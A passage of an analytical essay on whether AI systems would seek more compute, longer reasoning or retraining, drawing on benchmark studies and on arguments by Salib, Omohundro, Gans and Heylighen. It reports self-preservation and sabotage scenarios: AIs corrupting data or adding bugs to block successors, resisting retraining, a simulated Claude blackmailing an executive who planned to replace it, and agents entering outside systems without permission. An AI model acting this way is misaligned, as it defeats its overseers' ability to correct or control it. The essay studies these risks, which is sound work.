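which is positive only if p is less than r / (r + d). If revision corrects 20 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of right ones, it helps a model that starts below 80 per cent and harms one that starts above. Second thoughts can also do harm when the starting score is low. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, completed 49 per cent of a set of multi-step jobs in simulated phone apps. When it stopped to review its own progress after every two turns, it completed 34 per cent.

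Models sometimes get an easy question wrong by reading too much into it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as it reasoned longer. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and longer reasoning did not lower the models' accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests.

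In the same study, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions with five irrelevant sentences fell from 70 per cent in its shorter answers to 30 per cent in its longer ones. That result is harder to interpret because the researchers let R1 choose how long to reason. A confused model may write more, so the extra length may result from the mistake rather than cause it. When the researchers set the length themselves, the pattern did not appear.

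Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested an open model on 60 competition mathematics problems. They report that accuracy rose by 8.7 points when reasoning doubled from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, by 7.3 at the next doubling and by 1.1 at the one after. They also report a fall of 0.9 points between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, which they treat as firm evidence of overthinking. But they scored each problem once, so each answer counts for 1.7 points and a change of 0.9 is impossible. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of exactly where the harm begins.

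The evidence that performance levels off with more reasoning is much stronger than the evidence that it gets worse. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that models did much better on multiple-choice questions once they could reason at all, but improved little with further reasoning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which ranks models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, notes that scores typically level off as thinking time rises. For questions about images, *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a larger budget sometimes brought no improvement and sometimes led models to invent details.

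Models benefit most from extra compute when they get external feedback on their mistakes. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard programming tasks. With 5,000 tokens, it solved 73 per cent by reasoning alone and 93 per cent when it could revise its answers after feedback. With only 1,000 tokens, feedback did not help, presumably because too few tokens were left to act on it. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar effect on Humanity's Last Exam. Submitting more answers raised success by 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they were not.

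Better software can also help a model do more with the same number of tokens. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the program running it must drop or summarise earlier text. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI claims that its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher with fewer output tokens when the program summarised earlier text instead of dropping it.

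### Making many attempts and choosing one

An owner can run ten copies of a model on the same question at once, whereas a student can sit an examination only once at a time. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 20 per cent, ten attempts give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. In practice the benefit is smaller because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and somebody has to recognise the right answer.

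McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs that shared the same total budget. Using ten runs raised the success rate from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50 to 78 per cent on HealthBench. It added only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, because these tasks take many steps and a short run may end before making much progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. These figures count ten runs as a success if any of them succeeded, which assumes a perfect way of picking out the successful run.

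Yang and colleagues replaced that imaginary judge with real ones. They gave 100 programming problems to each of five cheap models. When each model answered once, 419 of the 500 results were right. When each model wrote three programs and picked one itself, only 376 were right. Many of the losses came from the model failing to name a choice, and submitting the first program in those cases raised the total to 437. The best method hardly used the model's judgement. Each problem came with a few worked examples, and submitting whichever program passed the most of them gave 453 right answers and cost 12 to 49 per cent less than using the model as judge.

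Another way to get more right answers is to use a better model. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 77 per cent right at about 5 cents a problem when it answered once. Three attempts and a judging stage raised that to 87 per cent at about 18 cents. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger and more expensive model, got 95 per cent right at about 10 cents by answering once. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours, which would cut the 18 cents to 9, but its model would still get more answers wrong.

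### Dividing a task among copies

Copies of a model can also split a task between them and discuss it, as colleagues do. Sotala expected digital minds to co-operate perfectly. Language models don't, and their conversations are expensive. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out the price of a debate in which K copies answer a question and then read one another's latest answers and reply, for T rounds in all. If an answer makes up a share r of the tokens in one separate attempt, the debate uses as many tokens as this number of separate attempts:

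K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

With five copies, two rounds and r at one half, the total is 20 attempts. With ten copies it is 65, so doubling the number of copies more than triples the total. The hypothetical firm of 80 people lost most of its working week in much the same way.

Comparing a team of models with a single quick answer makes gains from using more compute look like gains from teamwork. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies that made this comparison. The team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat one model that made several separate attempts. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points below a single model with several attempts or a matched budget. In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate between five copies 71.5 per cent, and a majority vote of five separate answers 74.7 per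 cent.

A mathematical result in the same paper may explain this. If every copy has read only the same question, no message between them can add information about the answer, so debate just uses more compute on what they already have. Discussion can add information when each copy holds different evidence, but only if the copies share it and combine it correctly. When the paper tested copies with evidence split this way, they did worse after debating than random guessing among the four options.

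Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tested when dividing work among AI agents improves results in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They compared one agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, a team with a co-ordinator succeeded 63 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for a lone agent. Team members could research news, company filings and effects on operations in parallel, while the lone agent took each in turn and ran out of steps.

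In a game that requires crafting objects in the right order, the lone agent succeeded 57 per cent of the time and the teams between 17 and 35 per cent. To craft a wall, the lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and pressed the button. The team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took an instant to find and everyone could already see the inventory. The messages between members used up steps that the team needed for the game.

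Across all the tasks, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than the lone agent on average, with large gains on some tasks offset by large losses on others. Kim and colleagues say in one place that they matched the two sides' maximum number of steps, and in another that they matched total tokens. If they matched only the steps, the teams may have used more compute, which would make their gains on financial analysis less impressive and their losses on the game more striking.

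Teams can also spread mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors multiplied about 17 times in teams whose members worked separately, and about 4 times when a co-ordinator checked their work. How well a team structure works also depends on the model. In *WybeCoder* (2026), which tested models on programs with a mathematical proof of correctness, dividing the work into smaller goals helped Gemini 3, but GPT-5 and two Claude models did worse with this approach than as a single agent.

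### Retraining the model itself

Retraining adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, to bring its answers closer to what the trainer wants. Fine-tuning does this to an existing model with a limited set of examples or rewards. A developer can also train a successor, usually with more data and compute. The owner pays for training once and the improvement applies to every later task, whereas running a model longer costs more each time.

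Retraining can also make extra hardware and parallel copies more useful. On FrontierMath, the oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off at smaller budgets, while most later ones kept improving as the budget grew. AISI found that, over the past year, the length of hacking task the best models could manage grew about 60 per cent faster when they had 50 million tokens than when they had 2.5 million. The owner of a better model therefore has more reason to buy compute for it.

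AI systems can already do some of this retraining. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), AI agents received a small, partly trained model, one powerful processor and ten hours to raise the model's score on a chosen test. In one case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max tuned a small Google model to 89 per cent on a test of calling software tools, where Google's own tuned version scored 67 per cent. The comparison favours the agent, because it tuned the model for that one test and Google tuned its version for general use.

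Across all the tests, the official versions averaged 51.1 per cent. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, ran the same benchmark on a different chip, and GPT-5.4 averaged 23.2 per cent. With extra tools for planning, preparing data and recording experiments, it averaged 26.9 per cent. The agents were well short of professional developers when the job was general, at least within ten hours. The models they trained were also small, and the results don't show that an AI system could train its own successor without people.

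A trainer cannot be certain of changing a model's abilities without changing its goals, because the same parameters govern both. Training also rewards a model's answers, not its reasons for giving them. If a company fine-tunes a support assistant on conversations from its most successful sales staff, the assistant will learn the product range, but it may also learn to steer customers towards expensive products. The company could discover this by testing, but only if somebody thought to look for it, and an agent trying to raise a score on one benchmark has no reason to look. Sotala counted the ability to change one's own motivations as an advantage of digital minds, but Bostrom's vegetarian refused the pill to avoid changing hers by accident.

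Running a model for longer doesn't change its parameters, but it may change its answers about itself. Gema and colleagues asked models about their attitudes and found that Claude Sonnet 4's answers expressed more interest in its own survival when it reasoned for longer. Not all of the other models showed this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4's answers are not evidence of what it would do if someone tried to switch it off.

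### The routes compared with a person's

The table sets the three routes beside an American college degree.

| | Person taking a degree | Longer run | Parallel copies | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About $180,000, mostly lost wages | Cents to dollars a task, rising with tokens | The same for each copy, plus choosing or co-ordinating | Ten hours of one processor for a small model, vastly more for a leading one |
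| Delay before the benefit | Years | Usually minutes or hours | Little more than one attempt | Hours to months |
| Reversibility | None, though skills fade | Complete, except for actions taken | Complete, except for actions taken | Good, if the owner saved the old version |
| Transfer to copies | None | None, as each run needs its own compute | Partial, through messages | Complete |
| Ceiling | A few IQ points, and a working life | Many curves flatten | Low if the task doesn't split or nobody can check | Unknown |
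| Risk to identity or goals | Usually small | Small | Small for each copy | Largest |

Compared with AI systems, people are most disadvantaged by how long they take to improve and by their inability to copy the improvement. A lawyer who has spent ten years learning her trade can't pass it on to an apprentice in an afternoon, while the owner of a retrained model can run a thousand copies of it that day. Copying also lowers the price per user. If retraining costs $1 million and a million customers use the result, each needs to pay only a dollar to cover it, whereas the cost of a degree can't be spread this way.

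The advantage in reversibility is only partial. A program can discard a bad answer and try again, but trying again won't unsend an email or restore a deleted file. For this reason, Yang and colleagues let their models choose between several plans for the app tasks but carry out only one. Likewise, restoring an old model doesn't undo what the retrained one did in the meantime.

Running a model for longer is more like a person working an extra hour than earning a degree. A person can add only a few hours of work a day, while a model's owner can add as much running time as the budget allows.

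### Who decides how much compute a model gets

People set nearly all the budgets in these studies. Gema and colleagues used a token limit and instructions such as "think harder" to control how long Claude reasoned, and used low, medium and high settings for o3. McFadyen and colleagues capped each run, and the testers in *PostTrainBench* gave agents ten hours. In ordinary use, a developer sets the limits and a customer pays the bill. The spending records in the previous section therefore measure how much thinking companies and users want from AI systems, and provide little evidence about the systems themselves.

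When the budget was generous, models often left most of it unused. In *ReasonLab*, models on the medium setting used between 7 and 20 per cent of their allowed reasoning tokens. McFadyen and colleagues invited models to keep refining their answers. Without feedback on correctness, a run ended only when the tokens ran out or the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 92 to 100 per cent of these runs ended because of repetition. On TerminalBench, where a model can always try another command, about a third of runs used the whole budget. A model that stops early may have little drive to continue, or it may have run out of ideas that more tokens would help it test.

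## Whether an AI would want to be enhanced

If an AI system, rather than its owner, could decide whether to rent more processors, run for longer or retrain, low prices would affect its choice only if it wanted to do these things. Some writers think it might refuse at least some of them.

### A change that lasts

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro argued that machines would have the same reason as Bostrom's vegetarian to guard their goals, since a mistake that slightly altered those goals would last as long as any improvement. He imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to change its goals, after which it burns them. He therefore expected systems to think carefully before modifying themselves. They would also study themselves first, because their designers may have buried the goals in a complicated algorithm, and a system can't protect goals it hasn't identified.

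Omohundro thinks this gives a system reason to be careful about changing its own code, but not to refuse to change it. He thinks even a system built to feel revulsion at such changes would find a way around the feeling, perhaps by building a separate program to do the forbidden computations.

An agent may also change its goals on purpose. Bostrom suggests that an agent nobody trusts could adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and let others inspect that goal, to get better deals. He adds that people often let their goals drift. For example, a couple who don't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it when it comes.

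An AI has more reason to risk having its goal replaced when it has more to gain from retraining. Suppose an AI cares about one task and has a chance p of completing it. Retraining would raise that chance to P if it left the goal intact, but with probability q it would replace the goal, and the task would fail. Retraining is worthwhile if (1 − q) × P is greater than p, or equivalently if q is less than 1 − p/P.

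| Chance of success now | Chance after retraining | Largest acceptable risk of a changed goal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 9% |
| 50% | 90% | 44% |
| 5% | 50% | 90% |

With these invented figures, an AI that already expects to succeed has little reason to risk changing its goals, while one that expects to fail should accept almost any such risk. Goal preservation therefore strongly discourages a competent assistant with a modest task from seeking enhancement, but only weakly discourages a system with a vast ambition and poor prospects.

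### Salib's argument that successors are dangerous

Salib thinks most AI systems would avoid improving themselves. He argues that an improved AI threatens the original in the same way that advanced AI threatens people, so a system able to improve itself has reason to fear a more capable one. He also argues that the system would probably recognise the danger in time, and that systems sharing this fear could jointly prevent improvement.

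Salib gives the example of an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The steel collector begins to take apart the hardware its maker runs on. Giving the successor the same goal doesn't help if that goal is to make as many paper clips as possible oneself, because the two AIs then become rivals. He expects most AI goals to refer to the AI itself in this way, because training rewards a system for what it does and not for what happens elsewhere in the world.

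The maker could instead arrange for both systems to gain from every clip that either one makes. Salib replies that a system's goals may differ from the reward its trainers programmed. In what researchers call goal misgeneralization, a system learns during training to pursue something that merely tended to accompany the reward. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people came to value food and sex for their own sake, and learning about evolution didn't change that. An AI rewarded for paper clips might similarly come to care about bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same reward, might discover that casting is quicker and come to care about that instead. The original would then regard its successor as a failure, even though the successor would make more clips.

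To preserve its learned goals in an enhanced version, an AI would have to find them among billions of parameters and pass them on. Human researchers face much the same problem when they try to make an AI share their goals, so Salib thinks AI systems would find it roughly as hard.

The argument works only for a system whose goals extend beyond its current job. An assistant that cares only about its current task loses nothing if a different model handles next week's tasks. The agents in *PostTrainBench* tuned other models because the testers told them to, and the job gave them no stake in what those models would go on to pursue. Salib warns that people might use narrow systems, with no awareness of their own goals, to improve AI, and he calls this a serious danger that his argument doesn't cover.

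### The order in which abilities arrive

Whether an AI holds back from improving itself also depends on what it can do when it faces the choice. Salib considers three abilities, which could emerge in six orders: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor (making sure the successor shares its goals).

| Order of emergence | What the AI does | Danger to people, by Salib's first estimate |
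|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

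Salib thinks the most likely sequence by far is that an AI will see the risk first, then learn to improve itself, and only later learn to align a successor, because easier abilities usually come before harder ones. Most people can follow the argument that a more capable AI might be dangerous, but only a few can improve AI beyond the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. In 2024, GPT-4 could already explain why one AI might have reason to fear another, although it was not very good at machine-learning research. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a while once AI systems reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment were the easier problem, AI systems might improve themselves without pausing, but people would probably have solved alignment too, so he considers that possibility good news.

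An agent can see a risk and still take it. Salib himself cites a survey in which over half of machine-learning experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance that people would lose control of AI, leading to extinction or something similarly severe, yet researchers have kept improving AI. By the formula above, an agent that saw a 10 per cent risk of losing its goal should still accept any retraining that raised its chance of success by more than about a ninth.

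Salib attributes people's continued work on stronger AI partly to an arms race, in which each company or country expects its rivals to continue if it stops. AI systems might avoid such a race more easily, because they could show one another their code, exact copies could predict one another's choices, and at first there would be very few of them. But people would still be building stronger models, and he suggests that AI systems might sabotage this work by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. An AI that did this to protect its goals would presumably also resist retraining by its own developers. Its reluctance to improve would therefore slow the development of more dangerous systems but make the AI itself harder to correct.

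### Gans's paperclip maker

Gans had already reached a similar conclusion with an economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He imagines an economy without property rights, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one holds. An AI that makes paper clips doesn't value strength for its own sake, but it can spend resources to become stronger and then seize more. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI continues until it is stronger than every human and holds everything.

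Gans then adds the assumption that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, so to gain power as fast as possible it needs an AI devoted to gaining power. The paperclip maker now faces what he calls a control problem, because this specialist would have different interests, would want more resources than the paperclip maker and everyone weaker hold together, and would be stronger than the paperclip maker. It would spend everything on gaining more power and return nothing for paper clips, so the paperclip maker never switches it on.

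Salib admires Gans's paper (*AI & Society*, 2026) but thinks it relies on two strong assumptions, that an AI can improve only by creating narrow specialists and that it can't align them. The result does depend on the first assumption, because in the earlier part of Gans's model, where the AI strengthens itself directly, only the cost of doing so holds it back. Gans doesn't offer the paper as general reassurance. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, on VoxEU, he concludes that the greater risk is a person who gives an AI the goal of acquiring power.

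### Renting hardware and running for longer

An AI that rents processors doesn't switch on another agent, so Gans's argument for restraint doesn't apply. It also leaves its parameters unchanged, and Salib thinks the danger comes mainly from changing them. He calls improving only hardware a "relatively limited and low-risk" kind of self-improvement. But he notes that the AI would have to carry out many complicated actions, perhaps including building a chip factory, and people might notice. Greater speed could also give the AI new goals. A human mind run as software at enormous speed, for example, would have different opportunity costs from the original person and would find it hard to deal with a world that seemed to stand almost still.

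An AI that can rent processors doesn't need a factory, since cloud companies already rent them to anyone who pays. The effect of speed is harder to dismiss, because Claude Sonnet 4 produced more statements of interest in its own survival when it reasoned for longer. But letting a model reason for longer is a much smaller change than running a mind a million times faster.

Exact copies fall somewhere in between. They start with identical goals, but Salib argues that copies with self-referential goals would compete, and that large groups such as companies and governments often behave in ways their members don't intend. How serious this is depends on the goal. Ten copies that want a customer's software to work can divide up the search for a fault, but if each wants to be the one who finds it, they have a reason to hide what they know.

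Goal preservation therefore makes some ways of improving an AI's thinking less attractive, but better thinking remains just as valuable to it. An AI that refused retraining could still rent hardware, and might rent more to make up for the training it had refused. If Salib is right about successors, that is a reason to expect such systems to seek more compute.

### Attitudes learned from human writing

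An AI might also be indifferent to enhancement because it resembles us. The clearest case would be an AI copied from a human brain, an approach Bostrom calls "predictability through inheritance". Such an AI might keep some of the person's motives even after enhancement made it far more intelligent. If the person never cared much for self-improvement, her copy might not either. Bostrom cautions that the copying or the later enhancement could corrupt the motives.

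Engineers train language models on human writing rather than copying them from anyone's brain. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a model which learns to predict what people write absorbs their values along with their knowledge. He calls these values "acquired preferences", as opposed to the inherent values of living things. If a user asks a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, the model will draw on what people have written about wire, machinery and factories. It won't propose human bodies as a raw material, however useful they might be in theory, because each step must also be plausible to the people whose writing it learned from.

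By the same reasoning, a model planning a birthday party won't acquire a data centre, because human party planners don't. But software engineers often recommend a bigger server, and scientists apply for more computing time, so a model that has learned from them should see extra compute as a sensible step in similar work. Human writing also records people's conclusions much more fully than the tiredness that made them stop thinking. If a model inherits its dispositions from that writing, it will probably seek compute where human experts would and show little interest in it elsewhere.

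Heylighen also objects that no agent could pursue a single goal as relentlessly as Bostrom describes. A chess player checking every possible game, with about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, would have to consider about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Living things and language models manage because they attend only to what they have learned is relevant. This is a good argument against exhaustive planning, but Bostrom's thesis doesn't require such planning. Chess programs beat people while examining a tiny fraction of the possible games. "Get more time to think" is also the kind of simple rule of thumb that spares an agent from searching.

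Heylighen's confidence that models will reject harmful steps is also too strong. He reasons that authors usually present arguments their readers find morally acceptable, but people also write crime novels and court reports. He concedes that a model might dig up compromising information about a user's boss to save the user's job, and that developers need to train models against such plans.

### Training that rewards finished tasks

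After a model learns to imitate human writing, developers reward it for answers that people like and for tasks that it completes. This training can replace habits it learned from that writing.

Suppose a model asks for more running time in only 1 per cent of its attempts, because few writers of its training text would have thought of asking. It succeeds in 60 per cent of the attempts in which it asks and 40 per cent of the others. If each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to its success, the ratio of asking to not asking grows by half each round. The model then asks in about 57 per cent of its attempts after 12 rounds and about 97 per cent after 20. Real training is less tidy, and asking would remain rare if the trainers deducted enough reward for each request to cancel its advantage.

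Training could also teach a model to want compute for its own sake. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world. Each chest required a key, and there were always more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key always helped. When the researchers then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before it opened the last chest. An AI whose trainers always gave it too little compute might likewise learn to gather as much as possible, and carry on when more no longer helped. It might equally learn to make do with little. The experiment shows that a system can come to value a means as an end, but it doesn't show that this has happened with compute.

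### Minds without an evolutionary past

Heylighen gives a more basic reason to expect that AI systems won't crave resources. A living thing must keep taking in food and energy to rebuild its body and stay alive, and natural selection has given it an urge to seek them. An AI doesn't need to do this, because data centre staff keep it supplied with electricity, and it does nothing if the supply fails. Its goals come from its users, and people choose AI systems for their usefulness, not for their ability to survive alone.

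Dan Hendrycks, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI systems. Systems differ from one another, some succeed better than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones, which satisfies the standard minimal definition of natural selection. He expected the competition to favour selfish systems that seek power. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that a process can meet that definition and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. Engineers look ahead, redesign whole systems at once and borrow ideas from competitors. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders can select for docility. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could be very dangerous.

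Domestication gives more reason to expect that AI systems won't be aggressive than that they won't seek more compute. Farmers have bred chickens that are easy to handle but eat a great deal, because fast growth is profitable. If compute helps to finish tasks, developers who select systems for the tasks they finish could similarly end up with systems that are docile but seek a lot of compute.

An agent can have a reason to seek enhancement without an evolved urge to do so, just as people file tax returns without any urge to. Bostrom warns against expecting machines to have human passions. An AI may even lack some human restraints, such as the dislike of mental effort, if people have it partly because their ancestors had to save energy.

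Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper, but Boudry takes it up in an essay for the website Human Progress. He argues that instrumental convergence assumes persistent goals like those of evolved creatures. A chess program tries to win, but it doesn't resist when somebody switches it off one move before checkmate, because its goal is confined to the game. He therefore recommends that designers make every goal conditional and limited in time, so that a system pursues it only while running and subject to further instructions. He suggests they might also add a rule that a system gets zero reward if it resists shutdown.

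Boudry's argument answers fears about self-preservation better than it answers the question of compute. If a system has one hour to forecast tomorrow's weather, it has no reason to care whether it exists next week, and little reason to begin a month of retraining. It still has a reason to want more processors during that hour. If it obeyed instructions, it might well ask for them, but it would not take them after its operator had refused. Boudry is also describing what designers should build, and if Salib is right about misgeneralization, a system may learn a more persistent goal than its designers intended.

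### What models choose

Researchers can also test the preferences of existing models. A stated preference is what a model says it would choose, and a revealed preference is what it chooses when the choice has consequences for it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested the revealed preferences of 20 models from ten providers. In each trial, a model picked one of two options and then had to start on it.

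In one experiment, models chose between two versions of a task, one with twice as many items as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. Models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This gap was wider in more capable models, even though developers train reasoning models to write more. Reasoning models also tended to choose the longer version of creative tasks.

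In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them preferred questions that the researchers had designed to elicit the kind of thing models write when they can write about anything. They strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Given a choice between the most and least popular types of question, a model would typically choose the more popular one 97 per cent of the time. In the last experiment, models chose between professional jobs and generally preferred scientific and technical work to real estate.

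A model that picks the shorter of two lists is choosing to do less computation, so these results show no general preference for running as long as possible. They resemble the card experiments in which people increasingly chose the easier deck. But a longer list of temperatures wouldn't make the model better at anything, so picking the shorter one doesn't show that it would turn down an enhancement. None of the three experiments offered a model extra compute for a task or a chance to improve itself.

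Wang and colleagues think that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. The preferences may come from human writing, where people complain about tedium, but the experiments can't confirm this. If that is the source, attitudes learned from human writing can survive training that pushes the other way.

The more capable models also had more consistent preferences, in that they less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. This fits Omohundro's expectation that capable systems will move towards consistent preferences, since an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles. But he expected systems to remove such inconsistencies deliberately, whereas the improvement in language models may be a by-product of training.

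Preferences can be consistent but weak. Wang and colleagues cite 2026 work in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' performance by appealing to their preferences and found no reliable effect. These models may be like a person who says she prefers tea but won't cross the room for it. If they have a preference for compute, it may be weak too.

### How far the prompt decides the answer

A model's stated wishes are a poor guide to what it does. Wang and colleagues cite research from 2025 that found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions. Choices are also imperfect evidence of what a model wants. Several of the 20 models strongly favoured an option because it was listed first or second, and the researchers had to correct for this. If a test always listed extra compute first, a preference for the first option could look like a desire for compute.

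A prompt can also give a model a whole role to play. In the Human Progress essay, Boudry discusses a simulation in which the model Claude oversaw a fictional company's email. Claude learned that a new executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the plan. Boudry argues that every detail in the prompt pointed towards blackmail, so Claude merely continued the story as such stories go. This is plausible, but he doesn't compare the result with that of a prompt without those details, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

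Even if Boudry is right, a system that takes compute because it is playing the role of an ambitious machine has still taken the compute. He concedes that this kind of role-play is reason enough not to give current agents free access to people's email and bank accounts. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission, and the owners bore the consequences regardless of what prompted the agents.

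Researchers could test directly whether a model wants compute by giving it points for correct answers, deducting some for every extra thousand tokens it requests, and varying both the deduction and the task. They could also repeat each trial with the options in a different order and with prompts that describe the model as ambitious, thrifty or neither. A model that requested many tokens for hard mathematics, few for medical advice and fewer for both as the deduction rose would be treating compute as a means to an end. One that requested as many tokens as its points allowed, even where more did not help, would have something closer to a drive for compute. If its requests changed mainly with the description, the results would mostly reflect the prompt.

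## How much the human record can predict

Armstrong and colleagues used people only as a counterexample. If some highly capable agents care little about thinking better, capability alone doesn't produce the drive. Predicting what AI systems will do takes a longer argument:

1. Greater cognitive power would have helped people to reach their goals.
2. People sought little of it.
3. They sought little because their drive for it was weak, not because its price was high.
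4. AI systems resemble people in whatever made that drive weak.
5. Therefore, AI systems will seek little extra cognitive power.

The counterexample depends only on the three claims about people, but the prediction also assumes that AI systems resemble people, and evidence about people can't establish that by itself.

### The evidence for each step

The best evidence that greater cognitive power would have helped people comes from schooling, because pupils whom the law kept in school did better later in life. The drug trials and the biology of the brain limit this claim, since improving one ability can impair another. The claim must also cover only cognitive power that people could have obtained. We can't judge a medieval farmer's drive for cognitive power by the fact that he never sought a faster brain, because he had no way to get one.

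People have shown little demand for pills, implants and voluntary study, but they constantly use notes, libraries, search engines and AI assistants, and companies spend enormous sums on compute. A defender of the argument could reply that only internal enhancement counts, in which case the conclusion would also cover only internal enhancement. It would predict that AI systems will be slow to retrain themselves, but not how many processors they will rent.

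Figures on lost wages, experiments on effort, and surveys about safe, free enhancements help show whether people had little desire for enhancement or were deterred by the money, effort and risk involved. These deterrents explain a good deal, and few of the Austrians who refused an enhancement said they didn't need one, but weak desire could still explain part of the record.

Whether people's weak drive for cognitive enhancement is a guide to AI systems depends on why it is weak. If the reason is that our ancestors had to save energy, it doesn't apply to software. But people may want little extra thinking because most of what they care about, such as friends, rest and a tidy garden, needs little of it. That reason would also apply to an AI system with similarly modest goals, though not to one that had to prove theorems. A model trained on human writing might also pick up people's attitude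 even if the reason behind it doesn't apply to the model.

Someone who is 70 per cent confident in each of the four claims, given the ones before it, should be only 24 per cent confident that all four are true (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). This is not their probability for the conclusion, because AI systems could still seek little compute for some other reason, such as having goals that expire when a task ends.

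The opposite prediction, that AI systems will seek a lot of compute, has a similar gap. Even if high prices fully explain why people haven't pursued more cognitive enhancement, AI systems that face low prices will seek a lot of compute only if they also have an ordinary drive for it.

### One case in many classes

An insurer who wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will live to 90 will get different answers from the records of women, of smokers and of marathon runners. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually treat it as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency within some group, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main accounts of probability face versions of it. His partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional on a description.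 The woman then has one chance of reaching 90 given that she smokes and another given that she runs marathons. He concedes that this doesn't tell the insurer which one to use.

A future AI agent also belongs to several classes, and they give different forecasts.

| Reference class | What it predicts about compute | What it shares with future AI agents | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical individuals | Use what is cheap and easy, and seldom seek more | Broad ability, and attitudes that models may learn from human writing | Fatigue, dislike of effort, short careers |
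| Unusually ambitious individuals | Seek a great deal, mostly by hiring people and buying machines | Long pursuit of demanding goals | The same bodies as everyone else, and a wish for status |
| Firms and states | Buy whatever they expect to pay off, and more when they have rivals | Can add parts, work in parallel and outlast any member | Consist of people, who can object or leave |
| Existing software | Uses what its owner allots and rarely asks for more | Runs on chips, and developers choose its limits | Has mostly had no long-term goals and no way to buy anything |

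Typical individuals have left by far the largest record, but they are a poor match for AI systems on price, since a person can't double her thinking for an afternoon by paying a few dollars. Even a complete record would mostly show how agents behave when extra thinking is slow and tiring to get.

Ambitious people show that human biology doesn't fix how much thinking an agent seeks. A company founder has much the same brain as her neighbours, but she may hire twenty analysts to add to it. However, we identify ambitious people by how hard they pursue their goals, so we would expect them to pursue the means as well. Their behaviour helps predict what AI agents will do only if we have some other reason to think the two are alike. One possible reason is that developers select systems for finishing difficult tasks.

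Among human cases, firms and states best match AI systems in what they give up to grow, since they can add people and machines without changing the ones they have. They also show that an agent can seek power and still hold back. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state that seeks power needn't destroy all its competitors, because it may care at least modestly about people in other states. But a state might also hold back because it fears retaliation or because its own citizens would object. An AI agent that nobody could punish and that had no citizens might lack those restraints.

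Existing software mostly works within the compute it is given. A web shop's hosting software may rent more servers when customers arrive and give them up at night, but the owner wrote that rule and set the maximum. Language models in tests often left most of their token budgets unused. Software has changed quickly, though, and a forecast based on the software of 2016 would have missed agents that can write and run their own programs.

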